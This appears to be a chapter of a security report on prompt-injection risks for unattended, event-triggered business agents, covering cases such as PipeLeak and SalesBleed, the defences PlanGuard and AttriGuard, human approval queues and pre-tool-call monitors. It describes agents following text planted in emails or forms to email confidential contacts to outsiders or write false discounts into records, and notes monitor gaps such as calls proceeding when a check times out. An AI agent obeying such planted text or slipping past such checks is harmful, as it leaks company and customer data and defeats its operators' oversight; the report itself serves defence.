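| What starts the run | What the request settles | Whose rights the agent uses | Who is watching |
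|---|---|---|---|
| An employee asks about one record | The record, and usually the task | The employee's or the maker's | The employee |
| An employee asks something broader, such as for a summary of her email | The task, but not which messages matter | The employee's or the maker's | The employee, who sees only a digest |
| A schedule fires | Nothing about this occasion | An employee's or the agent's own | Nobody |
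| An outsider's message fires | Only what the outsider wants | An employee's or the agent's own | Nobody |

In Zenity's copy of the customer-service agent and in Microsoft's invoice scenario, the attacker's own email started the run, so nobody at the company had to ask for anything. ForcedLeak, PipeLeak and SalesBleed all began with an employee's question about one lead, and the Einstein demonstration began with a broader request for all of the employee's open cases.

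Scheduled runs are easy to overlook because no outsider starts them. In Microsoft's example, a trigger fires every ten minutes, so a stranger who fills in a web form waits at most ten minutes for the next run. If the agent processes all new leads together, the stranger's text is also in the model's input while it handles other people's leads.

When an outsider's message starts the run, the outsider chooses the moment. He can write at three in the morning on a public holiday.

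The company can still review a run after it finishes. When Microsoft announced triggers for Copilot Studio, it also announced an activity tab, where the agent's maker can open a past run and see which actions the agent called and why. This is useful for an investigation, but someone has to think to look, and by then any email the agent sent has already gone out.

Running an agent unattended removes some interruptions that could alert a person to a problem. If a Copilot Studio agent lacks the login for an action, it asks the user for one and can't continue without it. In a chat, an unexpected login request might warn an employee that the agent is about to open a system unrelated to her question. Makers of unattended agents supply the logins in advance, and Microsoft says they can also instruct the agent not to ask.

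An employee's presence doesn't guarantee that harm will be noticed, though. The employee in the Einstein demonstration could see the agent's answers, but the agent did the damage through its tool calls.

### The label "zero-click"

Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" if the victim doesn't have to click on anything harmful. They use the term both for attacks that require no action by anyone at the company and for attacks that depend on an employee's request.

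*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) refers to an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, presumably the flaw known as EchoLeak. BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* describes an attack that it says closely resembles EchoLeak. A stranger's email causes an agent to include an image in its summary of a user's inbox, and private data leaks when the user views the summary. The user doesn't click on a suspicious link, but the agent is working on a summary for her. SalesBleed also needed no click, but someone had to ask about the lead. Zenity's customer-service agent needed neither a click nor a question.

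A company can tell from the label that training staff to avoid suspicious links won't help, but not who can start the attack or whether there is a request that software could compare with the agent's actions. In PipeLeak, the employee had asked for a review of one lead, so a program could in principle have rejected a search for all the others. A program checking Zenity's agent would have had no such request to compare with the agent's actions.

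The difference between an event trigger and a person's request matters less when the request is routine. If salespeople ask their agent about every new lead each morning, an attacker can rely on that question almost as much as on a trigger, so an agent without event triggers may be exposed too. A company that reads about a "zero-click" flaw should find out what started the agent's run before deciding whether its own agents are exposed.

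### The confused deputy

The problem of authority is much older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The compiler used its own permission to overwrite the records, which the user had no right to change.

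A confused deputy is a program that acts for someone with fewer rights and uses its own rights where it should have relied on that person's. An agent that answers email fits this description well. It can search the customer database and the sender can't, but it may run a search because of something the sender wrote. The agent is in a worse position than the compiler in Hardy's example, whose user could misuse only one input, the file name. A stranger's email can influence every tool the agent has and most of their inputs.

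Hardy's remedy was to have the user hand over the right to a file together with its name. The user in his story had no right to the billing file, so he would have had nothing to hand over. This remedy is hard to apply when an email comes from a stranger, who has no rights in the company's systems. An agent limited to the stranger's rights could not even open a case for him, so it has to use someone else's rights.

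### Maker credentials in Copilot Studio

In Copilot Studio, an agent that acts without a person's request has usually used its maker's credentials. Microsoft warns in its overview of event triggers that people who use a published agent may be able to reach information, or have the agent take actions, with those credentials. Copilot Studio shows makers a reminder of this before they publish.

BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling privileged access, describes an agent that answers questions in Slack about tickets in Jira, a work-tracking system. If the agent uses its maker's credentials, guest subcontractors can ask it about tickets they couldn't open themselves. BeyondTrust says Copilot Studio often selects the maker's credentials by default when someone sets up a tool.

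Microsoft's warning and BeyondTrust's example both concern users, meaning people the company has shared the agent with. The sender of an email isn't a user in this sense. Anyone who knows the mailbox address can send text to an invoice agent, but a maker who has shared that agent with nobody could reasonably think the warning doesn't apply.

A newer safeguard has the same gap. In a notice reprinted by the IT company itelio, Microsoft announced a check that prevents makers from sharing agents that rely on unsafe identities, including maker credentials not intended for reuse. Microsoft planned to open a preview on 24 July 2026. The check's stated purpose is to stop unsafe sharing, but a stranger can send a message to an agent that its maker has never shared. The check may still catch some of these agents, because the notice says it applies when makers design and publish agents as well as when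 they share them.

It is unclear how many companies use maker credentials. In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, BeyondTrust researcher Simon Maxwell-Stewart says that agents typically act with the maker's access, which is often much wider than that of the people using them. He adds that companies frequently leave out the controls that would limit the damage, because they have to switch each one on. He gives no figures, and in its own article BeyondTrust writes only that its researchers see the problem "time and again". The claim is plausible, since many people keep default settings, but BeyondTrust has a vested interest in the problem.

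Microsoft's overview allowed event-triggered agents to use only maker credentials, so any company that followed it and built an unattended agent with actions that need a login was using them, regardless of how many other agents did.

### The delayed move to end-user credentials

Microsoft appeared to contradict this in a 2025 notice, which Ferreira reprinted in *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation*. It announced that makers would be able to build a triggered agent and share it with colleagues, who would each supply their own credentials. The feature was due for general release on 2 June 2025, but in May 2026 the overview still described maker credentials as the only option.

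This is because Microsoft kept postponing the feature. Microsoft's plan for spring and summer 2025 listed it for August, but on 8 September the company moved it to the next release wave, its term for a half-yearly set of updates. Dynamics Communities' *Power Platform 2026 Release Wave 1* included it among the updates for April to September 2026, but Microsoft left it out of a list for the same period that dates from May 2026 or later.

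In a notice reprinted by itelio, Microsoft again announced triggers that run with end-user credentials, with a public preview set for 30 July 2026. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Share Autonomous Agents to End Users (Run-Only)* (2026) gives August for the preview and January 2027 for general release. These are planned dates and don't show that the preview opened on time. Existing triggers built with Power Automate, Microsoft's older automation tool, will keep working as before, so companies can't assume the change will apply to agents they have already built.

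The new option solves BeyondTrust's Jira problem, because colleagues no longer use the maker's login. But when an outsider's message starts the agent, it will run with the rights of the "end user", the employee who switched it on for herself, rather than the sender's. If a finance director switches it on, a stranger's email to her mailbox can start a run with her access, which may be wider than the maker's.

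Administrators can also block maker credentials, so that an agent's tools accept only end-user credentials. Microsoft's notice, reprinted by itelio, said this control would be generally available on 25 August 2026 and off by default. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026) says the control is meant to prevent unauthorised access to systems and data that the maker can open. If a company turned the control on before it had triggers with end-user credentials, its unattended agents would presumably have been unable to use any tool that needs a login.

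Another option is to give the agent its own account. Moore (2026), a vice president at Microsoft, announced agent accounts for Copilot Studio on 15 October in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*. He describes agents that belong to the organisation and remain when employees change jobs or leave. According to Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?*, published in November, supported agents can have their own Microsoft 365 account and a place in the organisation chart, and can join Outlook and Teams with limited permissions. Microsoft tells administrators to distinguish agents with their own accounts from agents that act on behalf of a user, because the access rules differ.

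Giving the agent its own account should make its changes easier to recognise in a log. It also lets the company choose permissions that suit the agent's job. But Hardy's compiler had its own permissions too, and they allowed it to overwrite the billing records. A separate account makes it clearer whose authority the agent is using, but it doesn't show whether a particular message should be able to make the agent use that authority.

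### PlanGuard

Some defences use the user's request to decide whether an agent's action is legitimate. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, have a separate language model, the planner, read the user's request and the list of tools before the agent does anything. The planner never sees emails, web pages or other outside content. In their notation, it produces a reference set

S = P(I, T) = {a₁, a₂, …, aₖ},

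where I is the request, T is the list of tools, and each action a consists of a tool and its inputs. PlanGuard then stops each call the agent wants to make and compares it with S:

1. If the tool and inputs match an action in the set, the call goes ahead.
2. If the tool isn't in the set at all, PlanGuard blocks the call.
3. If the tool is in the set but the inputs differ, another language model, the verifier, judges whether the difference is harmless.

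The verifier is necessary because models phrase the same thing differently. A planner may write a date as "last_week" where the agent writes "lastweek".

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on 1,054 attacks from InjecAgent, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 for both the agent and PlanGuard, and told the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output, so that the model's own resistance wouldn't make PlanGuard look more effective than it was. PlanGuard reduced the success rate from 56.90% to zero for attacks meant to cause direct harm, and from 88.67% to zero for those meant to steal data.

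The first two checks stopped every attack on their own, but without the verifier PlanGuard also raised false alarms in 27.00% of the direct-harm cases and 38.01% of the data-theft cases. The verifier reduced these rates to 0.97% and 3.28%. Gong and Deng's design therefore makes a strict check usable, but it requires two additional kinds of model call.

The result of zero is weaker evidence of how PlanGuard handles attacks that change only the inputs of a permitted call. InjecAgent's 1,054 test cases equal its 17 user tools times its 62 attacker tools, so the benchmark seems to pair every user tool with every attacker tool. If so, most of the attacks need a tool that the user's request doesn't call for, and PlanGuard's second check catches such calls. He and colleagues note that attacks on the inputs of permitted calls are generally harder to stop, because limiting the agent's tools has no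 effect on them.

The verifier also reads the reasoning that the agent wrote before the call. Planted text can shape this reasoning. Gong and Deng themselves criticise other defences for relying on the reasoning of a model that an attacker may have influenced.

All of this depends on the user's request, which Gong and Deng call the "absolute root of trust". They acknowledge that this is limited when the request leaves details to outside content. If the user writes "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can establish from this request that she wants to pay something, but not how much or to whom.

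### AttriGuard

AttriGuard, a defence that He and colleagues built, tests what caused each tool call an agent proposes. It runs the step again with the outside content altered to try to weaken anything that could direct the agent while keeping the information the task needs. If the agent still makes essentially the same call, the user's request probably caused it. If the call disappears or changes a great deal, the outside text probably caused it, and AttriGuard flags the call.

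The repeated run could differ from the original for other reasons, so He and colleagues added three refinements. They give the second run the same history of earlier actions as the first so that small differences don't build up over several steps. They prepare several versions, from lightly to heavily altered, because a light edit may leave a command intact and a heavy one may remove facts the agent needs. They also compare the two calls by meaning rather than exact wording.

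No fixed attack succeeded against the defence across four language models and two benchmarks. The defence lowered the agents' performance on ordinary tasks by about 3% and roughly doubled their token use. CaMeL, an earlier system that plans the work without looking at outside content, also stopped every fixed attack, but it lowered performance by about 20% and used about five times as many tokens.

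He and colleagues then let an automated attacker with full knowledge of the defence revise its text repeatedly. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases against AttriGuard on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other defences that had done well on fixed attacks. This is a strong result against an attacker that knew more than a real stranger would. He and colleagues caution that AttriGuard has no proof of security.

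Like PlanGuard, AttriGuard assumes that a trusted user has set the task. It also excludes cases where the user fully delegates the decision. For example, if a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit, the attacker can direct the agent just by adding an item.

AttriGuard still covers partial delegation. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to read a web page and then email Alice if it is in English or Bob if it isn't. The user has let the page's language determine which of the two gets the email, but an email to Carol would require some further influence from the page, which AttriGuard is meant to detect.

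### Checking an action without a request

When an outsider's email starts a run, the company has no trusted request to give to either defence. It has standing instructions, which the maker wrote before the email arrived. In Ms Ortiz's case, these might tell the agent to update a customer's delivery address when the customer asks.

| Part of the action | The manager's request | The standing instructions |
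|---|---|---|
| What to do | Update a delivery address | Update a delivery address |
| For which customer | Ms Ortiz | Whoever the email names |
| To which address | 12 Mill Lane | Whatever the email gives |

The argument about the missing request follows from this difference:

1. A check that compares actions with a trusted request can verify only what the trusted text settles.
2. Standing instructions apply to every event, so they settle the kind of action but usually not the details that vary from one message to the next.
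3. Those details are in the message, which an outsider wrote.
4. If the check leaves the message out, it has nothing trustworthy to compare the details with. If it treats the message as part of the request, the outsider helps to write the standard for judging his own message.
5. The check can therefore approve this kind of action, but not this instance of it.

Given the manager's request, PlanGuard's planner would produce one complete action. A call with a different address would go to the verifier, which could detect the error by comparing the call with the request. The standing instructions alone specify neither the customer nor the address, so almost every call would go to the verifier. It could still reject an obvious misuse, such as a change to 300 contacts, but could not distinguish Ms Ortiz's new address from one supplied by an impostor. Tasks like "Pay the bill in the email", where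 the details come from the email itself, are unusual among employees' requests but typical for event-triggered agents.

A developer who adds PlanGuard could also accidentally make an agent less safe by passing every incoming message to the planner as the user's request. The planner would then read the stranger's text, and anything the stranger asks for could end up in the reference set. PlanGuard would approve the attack because it matched the plan.

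AttriGuard would probably do better in Microsoft's invoice scenario. The agent records the invoice and confirms receipt because of its standing instructions, so it should still make those calls when AttriGuard weakens the email. The instructions give it no reason to search for unrelated confidential information, so it should stop making that call. This is only a prediction, because He and colleagues developed the method for agents with a user's task.

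A false bank account number on the invoice would be much harder to detect. AttriGuard is meant to preserve facts, and the account number is a fact the agent needs, so the agent would make the same call in both runs. The company has handed over this decision completely by He and colleagues' definition, since the email alone determines the number.

Genuine requests are also a problem for AttriGuard. When a customer emails to ask for a new delivery address, her email is supposed to cause the change. If AttriGuard removes the request, the agent may no longer change the address, and AttriGuard would flag an honest customer's change as an attack. If it keeps a neutral statement that the customer wants a new address, it would allow her change, but also one requested by an impostor in the same words. Better editing can't distinguish the two emails, because they differ only in who wrote them.

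The argument applies only to checks that rely on a trusted request, not to a filter that looks for suspicious wording or a fixed rule that forbids the agent to change bank details. It also doesn't make PlanGuard and AttriGuard useless for event-triggered agents. PlanGuard could still block a tool that the standing instructions never call for, which would stop many of the attacks in InjecAgent.

### How much a narrow job can settle

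One could object that a company can describe a fixed job more precisely than an employee can describe what she wants from a general assistant. The assistant needs many tools because she might ask for anything, while Contoso's invoice agent needs only three and does the same thing with them every day.

Copilot Studio already lets makers narrow a job in this way. Besides choosing the actions and events, they can set inputs whose values never change. Suppose Contoso's maker fixes the text of the confirmation email, except for the invoice number. A stranger might still get the agent to search for confidential information, but the agent could not put the results in the email. Fixing the recipient would help less, since the agent is supposed to reply to the sender, who may be the attacker.

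This objection is fully correct for an action whose inputs are all fixed. The standing instructions then determine each specific call as well as the type of action, and a program can check that every call matches them exactly. In this respect, an unattended agent with a narrow job can be safer than an assistant working for an attentive employee.

But somebody outside the company has to supply the invoice amount, the kettle's serial number and the new delivery address, or there would be no reason to read the message. The objection is also weaker for general customer service, where nobody can list every problem in advance. The objection narrows the argument to the inputs that have to come from the message, including some that criminals care about most, such as bank account numbers.

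### Known senders

A company can also check who is writing and limit the agent to that person's data. If Ms Ortiz signs in to her account before she asks to change her address, the software can let the agent open only her records. This is close to Hardy's remedy, because she gives the agent rights that she has herself. A request in her message for other customers' details would fail even if the model tried to carry it out.

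Signing in also supplies much of the missing intent. Ms Ortiz is entitled to decide where her own parcels go, so her message can serve as a trusted request about them. PlanGuard's planner could read it and produce a complete action with the right customer and address, provided the agent could access only her records.

The objection is strongest for existing customers who use a portal and weak for sales leads, who are almost always strangers. Ordinary email falls in between. Mail systems can check whether a message came from the domain it names, but not who wrote it, and criminals sometimes take over a real supplier's mailbox.

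A message can be false even when the agent knows who sent it. If the hotel buyer who invented a 30% discount had signed in under his own name, the agent would have touched only his record, but the retailer would still have sent him a quote for $5,600. A customer has authority over her own address and the sales director has authority over discounts, so the company has to tell the agent which facts each of them may decide.

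### Vague requests from employees

The last objection is that human requests are often no more precise than standing instructions. An employee who tells an assistant to deal with her unread email has said almost nothing about how to handle any one message. In both the to-do list example from He and colleagues and the unpaid bill example from Gong and Deng, a person makes the request but leaves the important details to outside text.

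Even a precise request limits an agent only if the software enforces it. In SalesBleed, the employee had asked about one lead, but the agent also read the accounts table. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test, Llama 3.3 70B replied to about half of the emails that its user had only allowed it to read.

This objection is largely right. The main question is how many of an action's inputs the trusted text specifies, and a careful maker may specify more of them than a hurried employee. Removing the human request therefore matters less for an assistant that manages a whole inbox than for one that updates a single record.

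Even when an employee's request is as vague as the maker's standing instructions, the employee knows which bill she meant and can tell the agent if it asks. The maker wrote the instructions months before the invoice arrived and may know nothing about it. Unless the company has arranged for someone to answer, the agent can ask only the sender.

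## Human approval and stopping a run

A company that doesn't want its agent to rely on the sender's claims can have an employee approve the agent's actions or have other software check them. It also needs a way to notice a bad run and stop it. These measures differ mainly in when they take effect.

### What each measure can still prevent

Suppose the hotel buyer's form, with its invented 30% discount, reaches the kettle retailer's agent. The agent enters the discount in the CRM, drafts a quote and sends it. The retailer could intervene in several ways:

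- **Approval before an action.** The agent prepares a call, such as the change to the discount field, and waits until an employee allows it.
- **Review of a draft.** The agent writes the quote, and an employee decides whether to send it.
- **Automatic check before each tool call.** Other software allows or blocks the call before it runs.
- **Alert afterwards.** Software reports a suspicious call that has already run.
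- **Switching the agent off.** An administrator ends the current run and prevents new ones.

| Measure | Once the agent has written the discount to the CRM | Once the quote has gone out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | An employee can refuse the next write or the email | An employee can refuse later actions |
| Review of a draft | A reviewer can hold back the quote | Nothing for this quote |
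| Automatic check | The software can block the email | The software can block later calls |
| Alert afterwards | Staff can correct the field before others rely on it | Staff can contact the buyer, but not recall the email |
| Switching off | The agent changes nothing further | The agent sends nothing further |

None of these measures restores the discount field. To keep false data out of its records as well as its outgoing mail, the retailer needs approval or a check before the agent writes to a record.

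### Approval when nobody is waiting

Approval is easy in a chat because the person who made the request is there to answer. By default, Glean, which sells AI agents for office work, asks the user to confirm every write. *Run actions without user confirmation* explains that this step blocks agents that start on a schedule or an event, since no user is present. An administrator can therefore turn on a setting that lets these agents write without approval. The confirmation still appears if an employee starts the same action in a session.

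The setting therefore removes the approval check only when no employee is watching the agent. It also applies to a whole pack of actions, so an administrator who wants unattended agents to post comments but not update records has to set up a separate pack. Glean advises administrators to test the agent in an interactive session first and to turn off destructive actions such as deleting. Copilot Studio has the opposite default. According to *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security firm Adversa AI, agents with event triggers act without approval for each action unless the company changes the configuration.

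A company can instead have the agent put its request in a queue for approval. Creatio, a CRM vendor, lets administrators choose which tools need approval, who gives it and how long a request waits. One option sends the approval request to whoever is chatting with the agent. This suits an employee's assistant, but it offers no protection against an outsider, who would be approving their own request.

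The company also has to decide what the agent should do when a message arrives at night and nobody answers the approval request. Treating no answer as a refusal is safer, but the customer then waits until the office opens, and the company loses some of the speed it bought the agent for.

### The dispute over PipeLeak

In PipeLeak, planted text in a sales lead made an Agentforce agent email many other lead records to an outsider. Salesforce and Capsule Security, which found the flaw, disagreed about whether human approval was a reasonable answer. CSO Online reports that Salesforce pointed to the optional approval controls it already offered. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, replied in VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026): "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent". He added that such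 a system is only a person clicking through the agent's actions.

Well before this dispute, on 14 August 2025, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* that two standard actions for updating customers' contact details would need human confirmation, to reduce the risk of prompt injection. Zenity's researchers had made Einstein overwrite contact details at Black Hat that month, though Salesforce doesn't mention them. On 25 August Salesforce added eight more actions, including creating a case, commenting on one, cancelling an order and resetting a password. It recommended that customers require confirmation for sensitive actions they had built themselves.

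In an older guide to Agentforce, Salesforce gave a stronger assurance: "We never automatically send an email, update, or delete any data" without letting the user review it first. A customer who remembered that sentence might not expect approval to be an optional setting.

Paz's objection applies to requiring approval for every operation, but Agentforce lets a company require it for only some actions. An employee who had to approve only outgoing emails could have stopped the leak if she had read the email. VentureBeat's article recommends approval of external messages as an interim measure. Capsule also sells an alternative to human approval. Help Net Security reports that its software evaluates an agent's actions as they happen and can block them.

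Capsule had a stronger argument about the defaults. It argued that a system built for automation shouldn't let untrusted input redefine the agent's goals, and an optional setting protects only customers who know they need it. Salesforce seems to have accepted part of this, since it then turned on confirmation by default for agents' email actions, according to Claw Times. But Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks* warns that custom actions can still send email without confirmation unless the company turns it on for each one. Presumably the new default covers only Salesforce's own actions.

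### A sales workflow without approval

Many companies may never get as far as choosing which actions need approval. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP* describes a test of OpenAI's Agent Builder, a tool that lets people without programming skills assemble a workflow from several agents. The researchers ran the test about a week after its release. They built a workflow for handling sales leads, with three agents in a row:

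1. One agent reads the submissions to a public Google Form.
2. Another fetches the past week's new leads and contacts from Salesforce.
3. The last one receives both sets of data, writes to promising leads and creates new contacts. It can send email through Gmail.

The researchers then submitted a form containing planted instructions. The last agent followed them and emailed the Salesforce contacts to an address that stood in for an attacker's. The attack still worked after the researchers added Agent Builder's optional filter for such instructions at its default settings. The agent that read the forms had identified an injection and did not act on it, but it treated passing the text along as acceptable.

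PromptArmor deliberately left out human approval because it had seen business teams build similar workflows without it. It explains that salespeople, who may think less about security, often set up these workflows, and that people build them "for the explicit purpose of taking themselves out of the loop". PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI risks and doesn't say how many teams it observed, so this is an informed impression, not a measurement. It is still believable, because the same wish to be out of the loop explains why Glean's customers would switch confirmation off.

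In an article on Salesforce, PromptArmor lists human approval among the protections that an Agentforce agent's tool calls require. OpenAI also recommends a human in the loop for Agent Builder, along with its filter and newer models. In the sales workflow, an employee asked to approve the outgoing email would have had a good chance of noticing other people's contact details, which a first message to a prospect doesn't normally contain.

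### The cost of approving everything

Workato's *User confirmation*, a guide from an automation company, recommends confirmation for every write, from creating a record to sending a message. For a busy inbox this is a lot of work. Suppose the kettle retailer receives 500 messages a day, and for each one the agent opens a case, fills in a field, creates a task and sends a reply. That makes

500 × 4 = 2,000 approvals a day.

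Reviewing 2,000 replies a day at ten seconds each would take one employee about 5.6 hours, and ten seconds is hardly enough to compare a reply with the customer's email. At a more careful 60 seconds each, the retailer would need more than four full-time reviewers.

The table compares this policy with narrower ones, on the assumption that ten messages a day lead to a bulk change or an email to an unusual recipient, with one approval for each.

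| What needs approval | Approvals a day | At 10 seconds each | At 60 seconds each | What goes unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every write | 2,000 | 5.6 hours | 33.3 hours | Nothing |
| Outgoing mail only | 500 | 1.4 hours | 8.3 hours | Fields, cases and tasks |
| Bulk changes and unusual recipients | 10 | Under 2 minutes | 10 minutes | Single changes and ordinary replies |

Requiring approval only for outgoing mail cuts the work by three quarters and still checks the step that the retailer can't undo. The email in PromptArmor's demonstration would also have needed approval. But the invented discount would still enter the CRM, where a forecast or another agent could use it.

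If only bulk changes and unusual recipients need approval, a reviewer could spend ten minutes examining each case and finish in under two hours. This policy would catch a change to 300 contacts but miss a single false discount. Its usefulness also depends on what counts as unusual. A new address is a useful warning sign in a mailbox that serves forty known suppliers. At a public support address, most senders may be new, so the rule would send the reviewer almost everything.

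A sensible compromise for most companies is to require approval for bulk changes and for any single change that moves money or is hard to reverse, and to let the agent send routine confirmations without approval. Some errors will still go unreviewed, but that also happens when every action requires approval and the reviewer stops reading the requests.

### Evidence on approval habits

The best measurements of how people handle approvals come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and it uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

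Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. Anthropic also reports a more direct test of attention, in which it paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a coding environment without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

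The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures also make it possible to work out how far the two overlapped:

| | Testers refused | Testers approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic check blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Automatic check allowed** | 6 | 110 |

Requiring both the check and a tester's approval would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

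The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At ten seconds per approval, the retailer's reviewer would reach 50 prompts in just over eight minutes.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify a change in the default settings. The testers had no code or customers of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than a representative who has to answer for mistakes. This doesn't easily explain the decline within sessions, since they had just as little to lose at the start. But people who approve quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner, which could explain some of the decline. The exact percentages may not apply to customer service, but they are low enough to suggest that 2,000 daily approvals would be poor protection.

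Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of these rejections are surely matters of taste, because a programmer can dislike a safe plan. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with many small ones, which favours the narrower approval policies.

Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern, though less clearly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

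Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks bypassed. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. A summary on jc-aiwiki adds that this share rose above 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, while the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to replace some approvals with watching the agent and stepping in. A company can't rely on this when an agent answers email at night, because staff may not be watching.

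### Why a draft is safer but not harmless

A reviewer can correct or delete a draft reply before it leaves the company, but often judges the draft using other text the same agent wrote. In the hotel example, the draft matches the summary because both repeat the buyer's false claim. The reviewer would discover this only by reading the buyer's original message or asking the sales director.

Approval screens can have the same weakness. Glean first shows the user which application and record the agent would change, with a short description of the planned action. If the model writes that description, a message that caused the agent to choose the wrong action may also cause it to describe the action wrongly. For some actions, Glean then shows an editable preview of the actual fields, which is better evidence of what will change.

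Anthropic's automatic check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic didn't want those explanations to lead the check to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive tool results, because planted text often arrives in them. A human reviewer usually gets the explanation first and may have to search for the rest. A company could instead show the reviewer the exact recipient, the full text of the email and the source of any unusual claim before the agent's summary.

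The design of the queue also affects how carefully people read. In Intercom's queue, a reviewer can move between drafts and execute them with single keystrokes, or press "Execute All" to approve everything an agent prepared in a run. A button on the same screen opens the full context of the run, but a hurried reviewer will probably use it less often than the keyboard shortcuts.

A rejected draft can also leave information behind in the customer record. If the representative deletes the quote but not the summary, the next person or agent to open the record will still read that the director approved the discount.

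### Microsoft Defender's check before each tool call

Software can inspect every call without tiring, and Microsoft's security software, Defender, can do this for agents built in Copilot Studio. According to Microsoft's January 2026 description, Copilot Studio sends Defender the planned action and its inputs, the results of earlier steps, and information about the user before the agent uses a tool, topic or knowledge source. In the invoice-mailbox scenario, Defender also receives the search query and the context of the email that started the run. According to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025), Defender can also see the user's prompt and chat history.

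Defender then has one second to allow or block the action. Directions on Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that the agent continues if it receives no answer. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, which documents a rival product that uses the same interface, instead states that the company's settings determine whether Copilot Studio allows or blocks the call when no answer arrives in time. Microsoft may have added this setting later. A company should check which setting it has, because Defender gives no protection during an outage if unanswered calls are allowed.

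Microsoft's accounts of what happens after a block also differ. Microsoft writes in its developer guide that the agent skips the tool, but in its instructions for connecting an outside checker, it writes that the agent stops processing immediately. The difference matters in a hijacked run because an agent that only skips a call still has the planted text in its input and may try something else.

Copilot Studio records a blocked call in the agent's activity history with an error message, and Defender sends an informational alert to the company's security portal. Microsoft says the user also gets a notice, but a run that began with an email has no user to notify. If nobody reads the portal, the company may not learn that someone has attacked its agent. Microsoft says Defender also collects audit logs, which security staff can search for related activity.

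Copilot Studio doesn't call an outside checker for agents that don't use generative planning, which Microsoft terms classic agents. CrowdStrike notes that a checker can only allow or block a whole tool call, so it can't remove one confidential line from an otherwise proper email.

Defender blocks all three attacks in Microsoft's January article. The scenarios are Microsoft's own, and the company gives no figures for how many attacks Defender misses or how many legitimate tool calls it blocks. The scenarios explain how the check should work, but a buyer can't tell from them how well it works.

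### What published error rates look like

Anthropic gives such figures for the first version of its check in Claude Code. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. At that rate, the retailer's 2,000 daily writes would produce about eight false alarms a day, which one employee could easily review. The check also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though there were only 52 such cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the check did much worse in an outside test, missing 81% of risky actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

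Anthropic later strengthened the check with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that tested it with artificial attacks. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement didn't come only from learning the examples.

These figures come from coding sessions, where the check can compare an action with the user's request. Anthropic also tried a version that was given only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly asked for. An event-triggered agent has no user request to compare against, so a similar check for customer email might produce more false alarms unless the company writes precise standing instructions for the check to use instead.

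Security companies disagree about how far to trust software that judges an agent's intent. Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that such analysis "cannot always work" and that watching what the agent does is a more solvable problem. CrowdStrike still sells a check that runs before the tool call. The two approaches can be used together, but observing an action after it happens can't prevent it.

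### Alerts and the off switch

Trent's *Runtime Protection for Agents* points out that alerts based on detection after the event come once the tool has already run. A warning during the run isn't enough either if the software doesn't stop the call, as ShareLeak showed. Alerts are more useful for changes to records, because some time usually passes before anyone relies on the changed data. If the retailer learns within ten minutes that its agent has entered an unapproved discount, it can correct the field before the next forecast.

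Somebody also has to be able to act on the alert. A security analyst who sees it at night may not know whether a 30% discount is normal, or whether she is allowed to shut down customer service while she checks. The retailer should settle this in advance, for example by letting her pause the agent's outgoing mail while it continues to read and sort messages.

Switching an agent off prevents only actions it hasn't yet taken. DocuWriter's *Agent actions and approvals* says a user can stop an eligible request until a side effect begins. It also says that if the connection fails after another service may have accepted a message, DocuWriter doesn't report the message as sent or retry in a way that could send a duplicate. An administrator who stops an agent while it is sending an email also can't be sure whether the email went out, and should check the mail server's records before sending anything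 again.

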